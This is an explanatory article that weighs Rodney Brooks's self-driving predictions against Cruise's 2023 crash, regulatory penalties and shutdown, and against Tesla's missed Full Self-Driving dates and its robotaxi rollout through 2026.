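# Rodney Brooks's scorecards on Cruise's collapse and Tesla's missed Full Self-Driving deadlines

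## What did Brooks predict in 2018, and which forecasts was he answering?

Rodney Brooks is an Australian-born roboticist and a professor emeritus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and human spaceflight, and he has posted a scorecard grading them every New Year's Day since. Several of the predictions concern robotaxis, which are cars that people hire for a ride with no one in the driver's seat. Much of his recent commentary on robotaxis is about Cruise, the robotaxi business that General Motors (GM) shut down in December 2024, and Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, has repeatedly announced dates for driverless cars and missed them. Brooks treats both companies as evidence that the industry's forecasts were far too optimistic. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned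 by Google's parent Alphabet, has meanwhile kept growing, and its growth is the hardest fact to reconcile with his view.

Brooks joined the MIT faculty in 1984 and directed its AI Lab from 1997 to 2003. He was then the founding director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 2007 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and left its board in 2011. He later co-founded Rethink Robotics, which sold upper-body humanoid robots to factories. Hiltzik (2024), in a newspaper column on the scorecards titled *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, describes him as co-founder and chief technology officer of Robust AI, which makes robots for factories and warehouses.

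That job gives him a stake in how people judge robots, though not a direct stake in cars. Robust AI reprints Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (2026) on its website. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) contrasts his company's machines, which work without remote operators, with Waymo's cars, which have staff to help them.

### The promise and the grades

Brooks (2018) based the list in *My Dated Predictions* on the argument that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it works. He wrote that pundits face no consequences when their wild predictions are wrong, so he attached dates to his own and promised to review them every year until 1 January 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

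Brooks used three labels to date his predictions. NET 2028 means "no earlier than" 2028. BY 2028 means the event will have happened by then. NIML stands for "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which form a window.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) explained that he marks a date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and the event came sooner than he had predicted, and blue if he was too optimistic. He uses a paler blue for "no earlier than" (NET) dates that he had marked green but whose event still hasn't happened years later. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) counted 14 green predictions and one red across the three subjects as of January 2023.

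In January 2025 Brooks added a grade he calls "hemming and hawing". It is for events that look just like something he had said would take much longer, but still depend on people the companies don't disclose. He has since said he wants to count his predictions as accurate in such cases, because what arrived is not what the companies had promised.

### Who is driving?

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, which help determine whether a robotaxi counts as driverless. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must supervise at all times. The "supervised" version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla sells to car owners is a Level 2 system. At Level 3, the driver can turn their attention away in well-understood settings such as motorways, as Carrier Management (2017) put it, but must be able to take back control. At Level 4,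 the car needs no human takeover within set areas and conditions, and Level 5 removes those limits.

Remote assistance means that staff elsewhere answer a car's request for help or give it instructions, usually without steering it directly. Brooks gives the example of a remote worker telling a car to change lanes to get around a truck that isn't going to move. A safety monitor is an employee inside the car who can intervene, such as the Tesla employees who sat in the front passenger seat of the company's robotaxis in Austin in 2025. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving, which companies report to California during testing. When a car requests remote assistance, by contrast, it usually keeps driving itself once it has an answer.

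Brooks holds that a car that calls on remote staff falls short of Level 4, but he included no rule about remote staff in his 2018 table. He first stated one in a comment dated 1 January 2019, where he said that "driverless" excludes a human driver who operates the car remotely. That rule covered only remote operation, but in the scorecards after 2023 he also applies it to remote advice.

### The self-driving predictions

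Four of the 2018 predictions matter most for judging Cruise, Tesla and Waymo.

| Milestone | Date in the 2018 post | What Brooks has written since |
|---|---|---|
| A first driverless taxi service in one big US city, running between reserved stops and only at certain hours and in certain weather | NET 2022 (later printed as NET 2021) | Called correct in January 2022 |
| Such services in 10 major US cities, over a wider area, with the cars also used with drivers at other times | NET 2025 | In January 2025, unlikely before 2050 |
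| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Called correct in July 2026, ahead of its date |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off, even within a restricted area | NET 2032 | In January 2025, Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", but with humans in the loop |

The date in the first row changed between versions. The original post and the January 2021 scorecard both give NET 2022, but *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) and every later table give NET 2021, although Brooks has since written that he never changed the text of those columns. The change looks like a copying slip, and it does not help him, because he called the prediction correct only in January 2022, the earliest the original date allowed.

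The prediction in the second row requires robotaxis in ten cities, and the same cars must also have human drivers at other times. Brooks had in mind privately owned cars that would earn money as taxis, and in 2025 he wrote that he had been taken in by Tesla's promises of such cars.

Brooks also wrote in 2018, outside the self-driving table, that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" and not demonstrations, and that the true test would come when owners of driverless taxis made money. Only one row in the table, on self-parking garages, includes the word "profitable", so a reader who goes by the table alone will apply a looser test than he intended.

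Brooks expected delays mostly for reasons other than whether a car can follow a road. In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway at 90 kilometres per hour, while the people inside kept their hands off the controls. Researchers spent the next thirty years improving the driving, and in Brooks's view they neglected nearly everything else, such as picking people up and dealing with passengers who are not drivers. In 2018 sensors still cost too much, and questions of regulation and liability remained open. He expected cities to adapt gradually, with special lanes and with zones that keep driverless cars and human drivers apart.

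### The slide of industry forecasts

Each scorecard from 2021 to 2026 includes a slide of other people's forecasts, which Brooks says he was answering in 2018. On 27 March 2017 he took them from a website that collected such forecasts. The slide covers carmakers, their suppliers and ride-hailing companies, and Brooks (2024) describes it as a list of dates for Level 4 or Level 5 cars. Each line gives the year of the forecast in parentheses and the year the cars were due in blue. Brooks shades a blue year pink once it has passed without the forecast coming true. He adds an orange arrow where he has noticed that the forecaster withdrew the forecast or pushed back the date.

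The website's list survives, with some later changes, as Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*. The entries below are those that match Brooks's descriptions of the slide. They exclude forecasts made after March 2017, three at the bottom of the list (he said the last few did not fit), and a 2014 forecast by Musk for 2023, a year that Brooks says appears nowhere on the slide.

| Due | Forecast, with the year it was made | Dates |
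|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Audi, self-driving A8 (2014) | 1 |
| 2018 | nuTonomy, taxis in Singapore (2016); Musk, first fully autonomous Tesla (2015) | 2 |
| 2019 | Delphi and Mobileye (2016); Volkswagen's head of digitalization (2016); Baidu's chief scientist (2016) | 3 |
| 2020 | Audi (2017); nuTonomy, ten cities (2016); GM's head of foresight (2016); Ford's head of product development (2016); Toyota (2015); Ford's chief executive (2015); two Nissan executives (both 2013) | 8 |
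| 2021 | Ford's chief executive (2016); BMW (2016); Musk, regulatory approval at the latest (2015) | 3 |
| 2024 | Jaguar Land Rover (2014) | 1 |
| 2025 | US Secretary of Transportation (2015); Daimler's chairman (2014); Continental (2012) | 3 |
| 2028–2032 | President of a US insurance institute (2013) | 1 |
| 2030 | Uber's chief executive, driverless fleet (2015) | 1 |

These forecasts are less uniform than the slide's purpose suggests. Toyota's was for cars that could drive themselves on highways. The Volkswagen executive did not say that the first self-driving cars would be Volkswagens, and the GM executive was relaying what most people in the industry thought. Ford appears three times. Still, the list reflects the mood of the period. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* treated it as significant that large carmakers had joined Silicon Valley in naming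 dates, since they had the most to lose if things went wrong. In March 2017, however, the analyst Richard Windsor publicly predicted that carmakers would miss their usual target of 2020, mainly because no one had resolved who would be liable in a crash.

Ford made such a forecast in 2016, when it promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals, for robotaxi fleets, by 2021. A later chief executive, Jim Hackett, conceded that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", according to Autocar Professional's *Hands-off driving is not allowed in Europe despite tech existing*. In 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo, the joint venture that was supposed to deliver the technology.

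Brooks's running totals are inconsistent. In January 2021 he counted 12 of 21 predictions as missed, with three more due that year and then none until 2024. A year later he counted 17 of 23. In January 2024 he wrote that he was "batting 17 out of 17", with six left. Jaguar Land Rover's date passed in 2024 and three more fell due in 2025, so the total should have reached 21 of 23 by January 2026. Instead, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that 18 of the 20 predictions had fallen due and that none had come true.

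Counting lines and dates separately explains most of the discrepancies. The table above has 21 forecasts but 23 dates, because nuTonomy and Musk each gave two. Brooks seems to have counted lines in 2021 and dates in 2022 and 2024, which would make each of those totals exactly right. For January 2026 the same list gives 19 of 21 lines, or 21 of 23 dates. "Eighteen of the twenty" matches neither, probably because he missed a line. The reconstruction may be off by an entry, since Brooks mentions the chipmaker Nvidia as one of the companies on the slide, and the surviving list has only an Nvidia forecast from October 2017. On any of these counts two forecasts remain open, Uber's and the insurance executive's, so the error doesn't affect his main claim about the slide.

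### What a "no earlier than" date can test

Brooks predicted that a public freeway would have a lane reserved for cars in truly driverless mode no earlier than (NET) 2021. He would have coloured the date red if such a lane had opened before 2021, and green if one opened later or never opened at all. Nobody has built one. In January 2021 Brooks called himself "technically correct". A year later he changed the colour to pale blue because no one was even working on the idea, and asked whether he really deserved credit for predicting that it would not happen for a while.

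A NET prediction fails only if the event happens before the given date. NIML works the same way, with 2050 as the date. Brooks gave a BY date to only one of the 18 predictions in the self-driving table, that a major city will ban parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable area by 2031. The other 17 count as correct if the event never happens.

Brooks's predictions could still contradict the forecasts he was answering. The executives on the slide named years by which driverless cars would exist, so "no earlier than" (NET) was a natural form for his reply. If an executive expects a driverless taxi service in a big American city by 2020 and Brooks says not before 2022, they cannot both be right. But a green mark for a NET date doesn't show whether Brooks's own sense of timing was good. Somebody who had written NET 2050 on every line would have just as many green marks for things that have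 not happened, but more red ones for things that have. The prediction most at risk of a red mark is the last of the four robotaxi milestones, NET 2032, because Waymo began to offer something close to it eight years before that date.

### The 2026 house cleaning

In July 2026 Brooks retired the long tables. He explained that few dated predictions remain before 2030 and that many things had gone in directions no one expected in 2018. He will continue his New Year posts as summaries of each field, and will take up a 2018 prediction when its date arrives. He will also track five looser predictions for the decade to 2036, from *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (Brooks, 2025). His prediction about cars is that the success of self-driving in the United States will depend on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, and that its profitability will depend on how often humans intervene.

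In the same post, he graded seven predictions before their dates, three of them about cars, and marked each with asterisks. The boldest was that robotaxis would operate in 50 cities no earlier than 2028, which he declared correct 18 months early. Waymo served five major cities in 2025, and he believed it would reach its target of ten in 2026. To prove him wrong, it would then have to expand from ten cities to 50 in 2027, and he had not heard the company say it would try.

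He also loosened the test for this prediction. In 2018 he had meant cars that were really driverless, but now he was willing to count services like Waymo's, where a remote worker can step in. He excluded services with a safety driver in either front seat, and named Tesla as the target of that condition. The change makes his prediction more likely to fail, since 50 cities could more easily qualify before 2028. He did not extend it to the NET 2032 prediction, where it would have mattered far more. He leaves that prediction out of his count of the self-driving predictions still open, so he regards it as already graded.

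## What happened to Cruise, and what does Brooks say it shows?

GM bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016 for a reported $1 billion. Cruise began carrying people in San Francisco with no one at the wheel in September 2021 and charging for driverless rides in June 2022. Those dates come from an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published (Cruise, 2024). During 2023, Cruise let people on its waiting list book paid rides at any hour.

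In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, voted to let Cruise and Waymo expand in San Francisco without limit. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements first, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023). Cruise cars had already blocked traffic and gotten in the way of fire crews. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the car's passenger was hurt. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, then asked Cruise to scale back, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* by the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman (2024).

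### Why the car drove on with a person beneath it

At 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023 an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in central San Francisco. When the light changed, both drove across the junction. A woman was crossing the far side against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath.

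The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the technical cause, found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software did what its designers had built it to do, with bad information:

1. The software lost track of the woman as she tumbled off the Nissan. It last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, and it braked only because something unidentified occupied the road ahead.
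2. After a collision, the software chose its response partly by where on the car the impact had occurred. It worked this out from the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before. The car's own body hid most of the woman from its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. They picked up only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
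3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The software treated a side impact as less severe and responded by pulling over to the outermost lane.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane. But the software's map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.
5. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second and then moved off, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. The woman's body resisted the movement, and the resulting mismatch between the wheels' rotations put the software into a fault mode that stopped the car. Without that, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

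Exponent thought that neither the car nor a reasonable human driver could necessarily have avoided the first impact. Koopman, using Exponent's calculations, argues that the car had time to stop if it had braked as soon as the woman entered its lane. Nobody defends the car's driving on after the impact. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on, and Brooks makes the same point.

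Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the software should have needed their permission to move at all. This complicates Brooks's objection that Cruise's cars depended on human help, because in the company's worst accident the car did much of the harm by moving before a human could help.

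### Did Cruise withhold the video?

In his January 2024 scorecard, Brooks mentioned conflicting reports about whether Cruise had initially withheld footage of the dragging from investigators, and he left the question open. Investigators have since answered most of that question.

Cruise staff briefed several agencies on 3 October, the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full 45-second video at these meetings, but that internet trouble had probably kept officials at three of them from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise brought up the dragging, though more than 100 employees knew about it by then and notes from a preparatory meeting described it as "the biggest issue". The plan was to play the video without describing the dragging and to answer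 any questions. At an afternoon meeting where the video played without trouble, city officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman beneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Journalists saw only a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit her.

The California DMV gave a different account of its meeting with Cruise. It wrote in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage it saw ended with the car's first stop, and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October, after asking for it. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV, and it did not interview the officials. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out two further limits: the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

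The written record is much worse for Cruise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, received the full video on 3 October. But Cruise left the dragging out of the required crash reports it filed on 3 and 11 October, and first described it in a report of 3 November. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. Two months later it admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise kept to the agreement. The state utilities commission fined Cruise a further $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits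 to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

Cruise kept the dragging out of its official reports, although it did not hide the footage from the federal regulator. What the DMV saw on 3 October remains in dispute. In January 2024, with its review still under way, Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead, but Cruise's later admission goes further than that finding. Brooks understated the problem when he wrote in January 2026 that Cruise had not been "entirely forthcoming".

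### From suspension to shutdown

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Within days Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere, and in early November it recalled the software in 950 cars.

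Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 19 November. Ten days later GM said it would cut spending on Cruise by hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024. In December Cruise dismissed nine senior managers and then laid off 900 of its 3,800 employees. Cruise never carried paying passengers in driverless cars again.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business on 10 December 2024. It had invested more than $10 billion since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM (2024) cited the time and resources needed to expand the service, and Reuters also quoted an increasingly competitive market as a reason. GM moved Cruise's engineers to driver assistance, with self-driving personal cars as the eventual goal, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

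Fortune (2024) reported that Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, had made Cruise a central part of her plan to double GM's revenue by the end of the decade.

| Target | What happened |
|---|---|
| A commercial robotaxi service in 2019 (GM, 2017) | Cruise gave up the date in July 2019 and first charged for driverless rides in June 2022 |
| $1 billion in revenue in 2025 (Vogt, 2022) | GM ended the business before 2025 began |
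| Up to $50 billion in revenue a year by 2030 (GM, 2021) | GM ended the business in 2024 |
| A purpose-built car without conventional controls, for large fleets | GM stopped work on it in late 2023, when Cruise had about 400 driverless cars, all converted from an ordinary model |

The launch came about two and a half years late, a modest delay by the standards of the forecasts on Brooks's slide. Cruise missed its revenue targets by much more. It took in less than $500 million in total from 2016 on and had more than $10 billion in operating losses, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Its revenue over those eight years was less than half of what Vogt had promised for 2025 alone.

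### "They fooled me"

Brooks took three Cruise rides in May 2022 and about three dozen more in 2023, which he describes in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III* (Brooks, 2023). He sometimes waited more than twenty minutes, and sometimes a car came into view, drove past him and cancelled the ride. Cruise would never pick him up at his house and could send him two blocks away to meet the car. Pick-ups and drop-offs improved over the year in busy areas, but not on the quiet streets near his home. On his last ride, on 19 October 2023, the car stopped dead in a junction with another car heading straight at it, and he feared for his life. The other driver braked in time.

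On one of these rides, Brooks ran after a car that had driven past the pickup point. When he reached it, a person asked through the speaker whether he was having trouble unlocking the door. He therefore knew that Cruise staff watched over passengers, but he did not know that staff also helped the cars drive.

Brooks learned from a New York Times article of 3 November 2023 that people were monitoring Cruise's cars, and he treats this finding as decisive. According to the passage he quotes, Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, and they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The newspaper attributed the intervention rate to two people familiar with the operation. Brooks wrote that he had thought nobody was monitoring the cars as they drove, and was embarrassed that the company had fooled him.

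Vogt replied the next day that Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. He explained that the newspaper's figure was how often a car opened a session with the remote staff. The software often did this before it was sure it needed help, and the car resolved many of these sessions before a human had looked. Many others were requests to confirm that the car could proceed, which took seconds. Vogt also believed that the staffing figure included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars, and he said that Cruise had hired more assistants than a small fleet needed in order to handle bursts of requests.

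The two sets of figures are compatible, because one is requests per mile and the other is a share of time. If a Cruise car averaged 12 miles per hour in city traffic, it would cover 2.5 to 5 miles in roughly 12 to 25 minutes. Since 2–4% of that time is between 15 seconds and a minute, one session of that average length per interval would fit both the newspaper's account and Vogt's.

Brooks has sometimes confused the two measures. In the post about his rides, he wrote that humans had intervened in almost 5% of the *rides*, which is not what Vogt said. The true share of rides must have been far higher, since a trip of a few miles would usually include at least one request for help. The error therefore weakens Brooks's case. In January 2024 he wrote that Cruise had "human drivers" for the situations its robots could not handle. A year later he described remote help more accurately, as advice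 rather than direct control, and put the rate for robotaxis in general at once every one to two miles. In 2026 he put it at once every few miles.

### What human help does to the economics

Brooks argues that the whole point of a driverless taxi is to avoid paying a driver. If the company pays remote staff instead, it loses part of that saving. Investors then have less reason to fund the service, and it spreads to new cities more slowly. He therefore expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether robotaxis make money.

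The strength of the argument depends on how many cars one person can assist. If each car needs help 2–4% of the time, one assistant could in principle cover 25 to 50 cars, at a few per cent of the cost of a driver in each. In practice requests overlap, so a company needs spare staff to keep cars from waiting. Vogt expected each assistant to cover more cars as the fleet grew, and he thought cars already needed help so rarely that reducing the rate further would save little money.

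The passage Brooks quotes does not make clear whether the newspaper's worse-sounding figure, 1.5 workers per vehicle, counts all of Cruise's operations staff or only those on duty at any one moment. A taxi that runs around the clock needs about four full-time drivers to cover the 168 hours in a week. Cruise was therefore already using fewer people per car than such a taxi if the figure counts all staff, but more if it counts only those on duty. Vogt's point about cleaners and chargers does not fully answer Brooks, since a robotaxi company has to pay for that work too. By 2026 Brooks was counting such staff in his own argument, and noted that taxi drivers do these jobs as part of their work.

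Cruise's finances cannot show who is right, because Brooks's argument is about whether a mature service can cover its costs, and Cruise closed long before it became one. Cruise had 3,800 employees and about 400 driverless cars, or more than nine employees per car, not counting the remote assistants, who were contractors. Most of the money must have gone on developing the technology and preparing to expand.

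### How much of the collapse was about the technology?

Brooks has drawn a different lesson from Cruise in each scorecard. In 2024 he treated it mainly as a case of hype, in which a company had passed off assisted cars as driverless. In 2025, after GM decided to shut Cruise down, he wrote that this left only Waymo making a real attempt at a robotaxi business in the United States. He thought that if Waymo could not expand with profitability in sight within two years, large-scale use of remotely assisted cars would be dead for at least a decade or two. In 2026 he called Cruise the industry's first leader, now "dead, deceased", and concluded that any newcomer would need a great deal of capital.

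The technology played a part. The car misjudged a collision in a way no attentive driver would have, and the DMV's first ground for the suspension was that the cars were unsafe. NHTSA was investigating whether the cars drove carefully enough around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. But by early November 2023 Cruise had a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary. Engineers could fix that defect in weeks, although nobody could know how many similar ones remained.

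Cruise's handling of the crash probably mattered more to the suspension than the crash itself. The DMV had had the full video since 13 October. On the evening of 16 October, according to a Cruise employee's message, a DMV official indicated that the department wanted to close the matter before moving on to Cruise's expansion plan. A week later a consultant told Cruise that the department was furious because it did not believe it had been shown the full video, and the suspension came the next day. Quinn Emanuel called it a "self-inflicted wound". But this account comes entirely from Cruise's side, and the DMV might have suspended the permits on safety grounds even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning.

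The suspension does not fully explain the shutdown either, because GM kept funding Cruise for more than a year afterwards. GM was also scaling back its electric car plans at the time, so robotaxis were not the only expensive project it was cutting. Companies have reasons to blame the market instead of their own mistakes, and Cruise had lost a year to the suspension while Waymo kept expanding.

Taken at face value, GM's first reason supports Brooks's 2018 argument that deploying a technology widely takes much longer than showing that it works. The competition GM cited is weaker support for his argument, because it came largely from Waymo, which also relied on remote staff and was still adding cities.

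## How often has Tesla missed its self-driving dates, and is Brooks's account accurate?

Unlike Cruise, which ran a robotaxi service and lost it, Tesla went most of a decade without one while Musk kept naming dates for its launch. He has made at least one such forecast every year since 2014. The table gives one from each year through 2025 and two from 2026.

| Date | What Musk said | Due | Outcome |
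|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | "get in the car, go to sleep and wake up at your destination" | 2023 | Not met |
| October 2015 | "full autonomy in about three years, maybe a bit sooner" | 2018 | Not met |
| October 2016 | "demonstration drive of full autonomy all the way from LA to New York" | End of 2017 | Tesla never gave it |
| Spring 2017 (TED talk) | A driver will be able to sleep at the wheel in "about two years" | 2019 | Not met |
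| November 2018 (podcast) | "I think we'll get to full self-driving next year" | 2019 | Not met |
| April 2019 (Tesla event) | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Not met |
| July 2020 | "the basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year" | 2020 | Not met |
| January 2021 (earnings call) | The car will drive itself with "reliability in excess of a human this year" | 2021 | Not met |
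| August 2022 | "self-driving in wide release at least in the U.S." | 2022 | Wide release in November 2022, but drivers had to supervise |
| July 2023 | "maybe what you would call four or five, I think later this year" | 2023 | Not met |
| October 2024 (Cybercab event) | "unsupervised FSD in Texas and California next year" | 2025 | Not met; robotaxis only, in Texas, from January 2026 |
| January 2025 (earnings call) | "unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June" | June 2025 | Service began on 22 June with safety monitors |
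| January 2026 (earnings call) | "dozens of major cities by the end of the year" | End of 2026 | Eight by early December |
| December 2026 (annual meeting) | He would be "shocked" if the software did not work worldwide next year | 2027 | Open |

### Has it been the same promise every year?

In January 2024 Brooks wrote that Musk had promised full self-driving for "this year" every year since 2014, ten years in all. A year later Brooks wrote that the latest forecast was the 11th in a row to predict the same milestone for the following year.

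Musk did make a forecast in each of those years, and none of the forecasts led to a Tesla that its owner could leave to drive itself. But his timelines varied. In October 2014 he said full autonomy was nine years away. For 2015 he promised a car that could handle 90% of driving, mainly on highways, and Tesla released Autopilot for highways in October 2015. During 2015 he said full autonomy was two or three years away, and in June 2016 he said less than two. From 2018 on, he promised it every year for that year or the next. Brooks's description therefore fits six of the ten years in his first count and seven of the eleven in his second.

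Tesla's milestone also changed, from a coast-to-coast demonstration in 2016 to a million robotaxis in 2019, better-than-human reliability in 2021 and a paid service in a single city in 2025. Brooks reports the outcomes correctly but is imprecise about what was promised. A more exact account would have supported his argument equally well, because the time left until the promised date shrank from nine years to about one by 2018 and then stopped shrinking.

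### "A complete lie"

Brooks made his harshest charge in the 2024 scorecard, where he recommended a Rolling Stone article about Tesla's promotion of self-driving and called the company's claims "a complete lie". A wrong forecast is a lie only if the forecaster doesn't believe it, and the public evidence on that is mixed. In January 2021 Musk told investors he was highly confident that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. By March, Tesla had told the California DMV that Full Self-Driving was not capable of autonomous driving. These statements don't contradict each other, because Musk was predicting what the car would do later and Tesla was describing what it could do then, but Tesla was clearly more careful with its regulator than Musk was with investors.

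Musk has also hedged in public. In July 2023 he said he had been wrong before and might be wrong again, and in October 2024 he said he tended to be "a little optimistic with time frames". Investors sued Tesla for securities fraud over his forecasts. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024 but allowed them to file again. The judge accepted Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism. The ruling did not establish whether Musk believed his dates, so Brooks's word "lie" remains unproven.

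In the same passage, Brooks cites a reanalysis of Tesla's crash statistics by Noah Goodall of the Virginia Transportation Research Council. By Tesla's figures, cars using Level 2 assistance crashed 43% less often than cars at Level 1, where the software helps with steering or speed but not both. But drivers use Level 2 more on freeways, where all cars crash less per mile. After Goodall adjusted for this, the difference fell to 10%. He also calculated that adjusting for drivers' ages would raise the reported crash rates by 11%. He could not compare Teslas directly with the general public because Tesla had not clearly said how severe a crash had to be to count.

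All these cars had drivers who were supposed to be watching the road, so neither 43% nor 10% measures how a Tesla would do on its own. Goodall's work is more useful for judging Tesla's later claims. In December 2026 Tesla said that cars using its driver assistance had serious crashes at a ninth of the US average rate, and at a sixth away from highways, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the annual meeting. Separating out the highways partly meets Goodall's main objection, but Tesla is still comparing its customers, in fairly new cars, with everyone else on the road.

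### Were the cars at the 2024 event remotely driven?

In October 2024 Tesla unveiled the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, on a Hollywood studio lot. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that Tesla had presented both the cars and the humanoid robots at the event as autonomous, but that people were operating all of them remotely.

Brooks refers readers to a later part of the scorecard for details, but that part covers only the robots. Guests who thought they were talking to an AI were talking to a person elsewhere, and staff kept guests away from the robots when the robots were walking. On the cars, Brooks points out that Tesla was hiring remote operators, but that is evidence about the service Tesla was planning, not about that evening. He also links to a Reuters article, but notes that it doesn't discuss how the demonstrations worked. His claim about the cars may be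 true, but he has not supported it. Even a fully autonomous drive around a studio lot would have shown little about how the cars would handle city traffic.

### Austin and the promised cities

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, to invited riders in June 2025. Each car carried a safety monitor who could stop it with a button. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks put the original fleet at 30 cars and wrote that Tesla had reported at least seven accidents by October. In July, Musk was aiming to offer autonomous rides to half the US population by the end of 2025. In October he said the Austin fleet would reach 500 cars by the end of the year. In November he said it would double, which Brooks took to mean 60 cars, and Brooks had no information that even this had happened.

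Brooks also listed six cities where Musk wanted the service by the end of 2025: Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston. He wrote that Tesla was not operating in any of them. That is wrong about San Francisco, because Tesla had been offering rides in the Bay Area since 30 July 2025, with an employee in the driver's seat. Brooks may have meant that none of the six had a service like Austin's, where the driver's seat was normally empty, which would be correct. The Bay Area rides did not fulfil Musk's promise, because they were not driverless.

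### What Tesla did in 2026

In the same scorecard, Brooks called Tesla's service a "facade" and wrote that the company was "not on a path to becoming a real service". Three weeks later, on 22 January, Tesla began running some of its Austin cars without a monitor. It launched the service in Dallas and Houston in April, and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, all with no employee in the car. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised by 20 August.

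Brooks was further off about the Cybercab. In January 2026 he thought cars without a steering wheel were "years away from any realistic deployment", and that they might never come because humanoid robots would distract Musk. But Tesla began paid Cybercab rides in Austin on 3 September.

In a late July 2026 post, Brooks wrote that all of Tesla's taxis had a human driver on board or in a chase car right behind. He was right about the Bay Area, but by then Tesla had been carrying passengers for six months in some cars with no employee inside. His claim holds for those cars only if a chase car followed each one, and he gives no evidence that this happened across six metropolitan areas.

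Tesla's Robotaxi service was still small in the autumn. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reported that as of 21 October it operated in six metropolitan areas and had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles in total. Most zones covered small parts of their cities, and the cars kept to slower routes and largely avoided highways.

Tesla added Fort Worth and San Antonio in November and moved all eight areas to round-the-clock service. By early December it was reporting 10 million driverless miles, according to 财闻, up 8 million in about six weeks. The fleet was also growing fast. Texas had 811 Tesla robotaxis on its register on 21 October and 1,958 on 4 December, more than it had for Waymo. If Tesla drove all the extra miles after the October count, they come to about 135 a day for each car on the Texas register, which is reasonable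 for a taxi. However, some registered cars may not have been carrying passengers, and including the Florida cars would lower the average.

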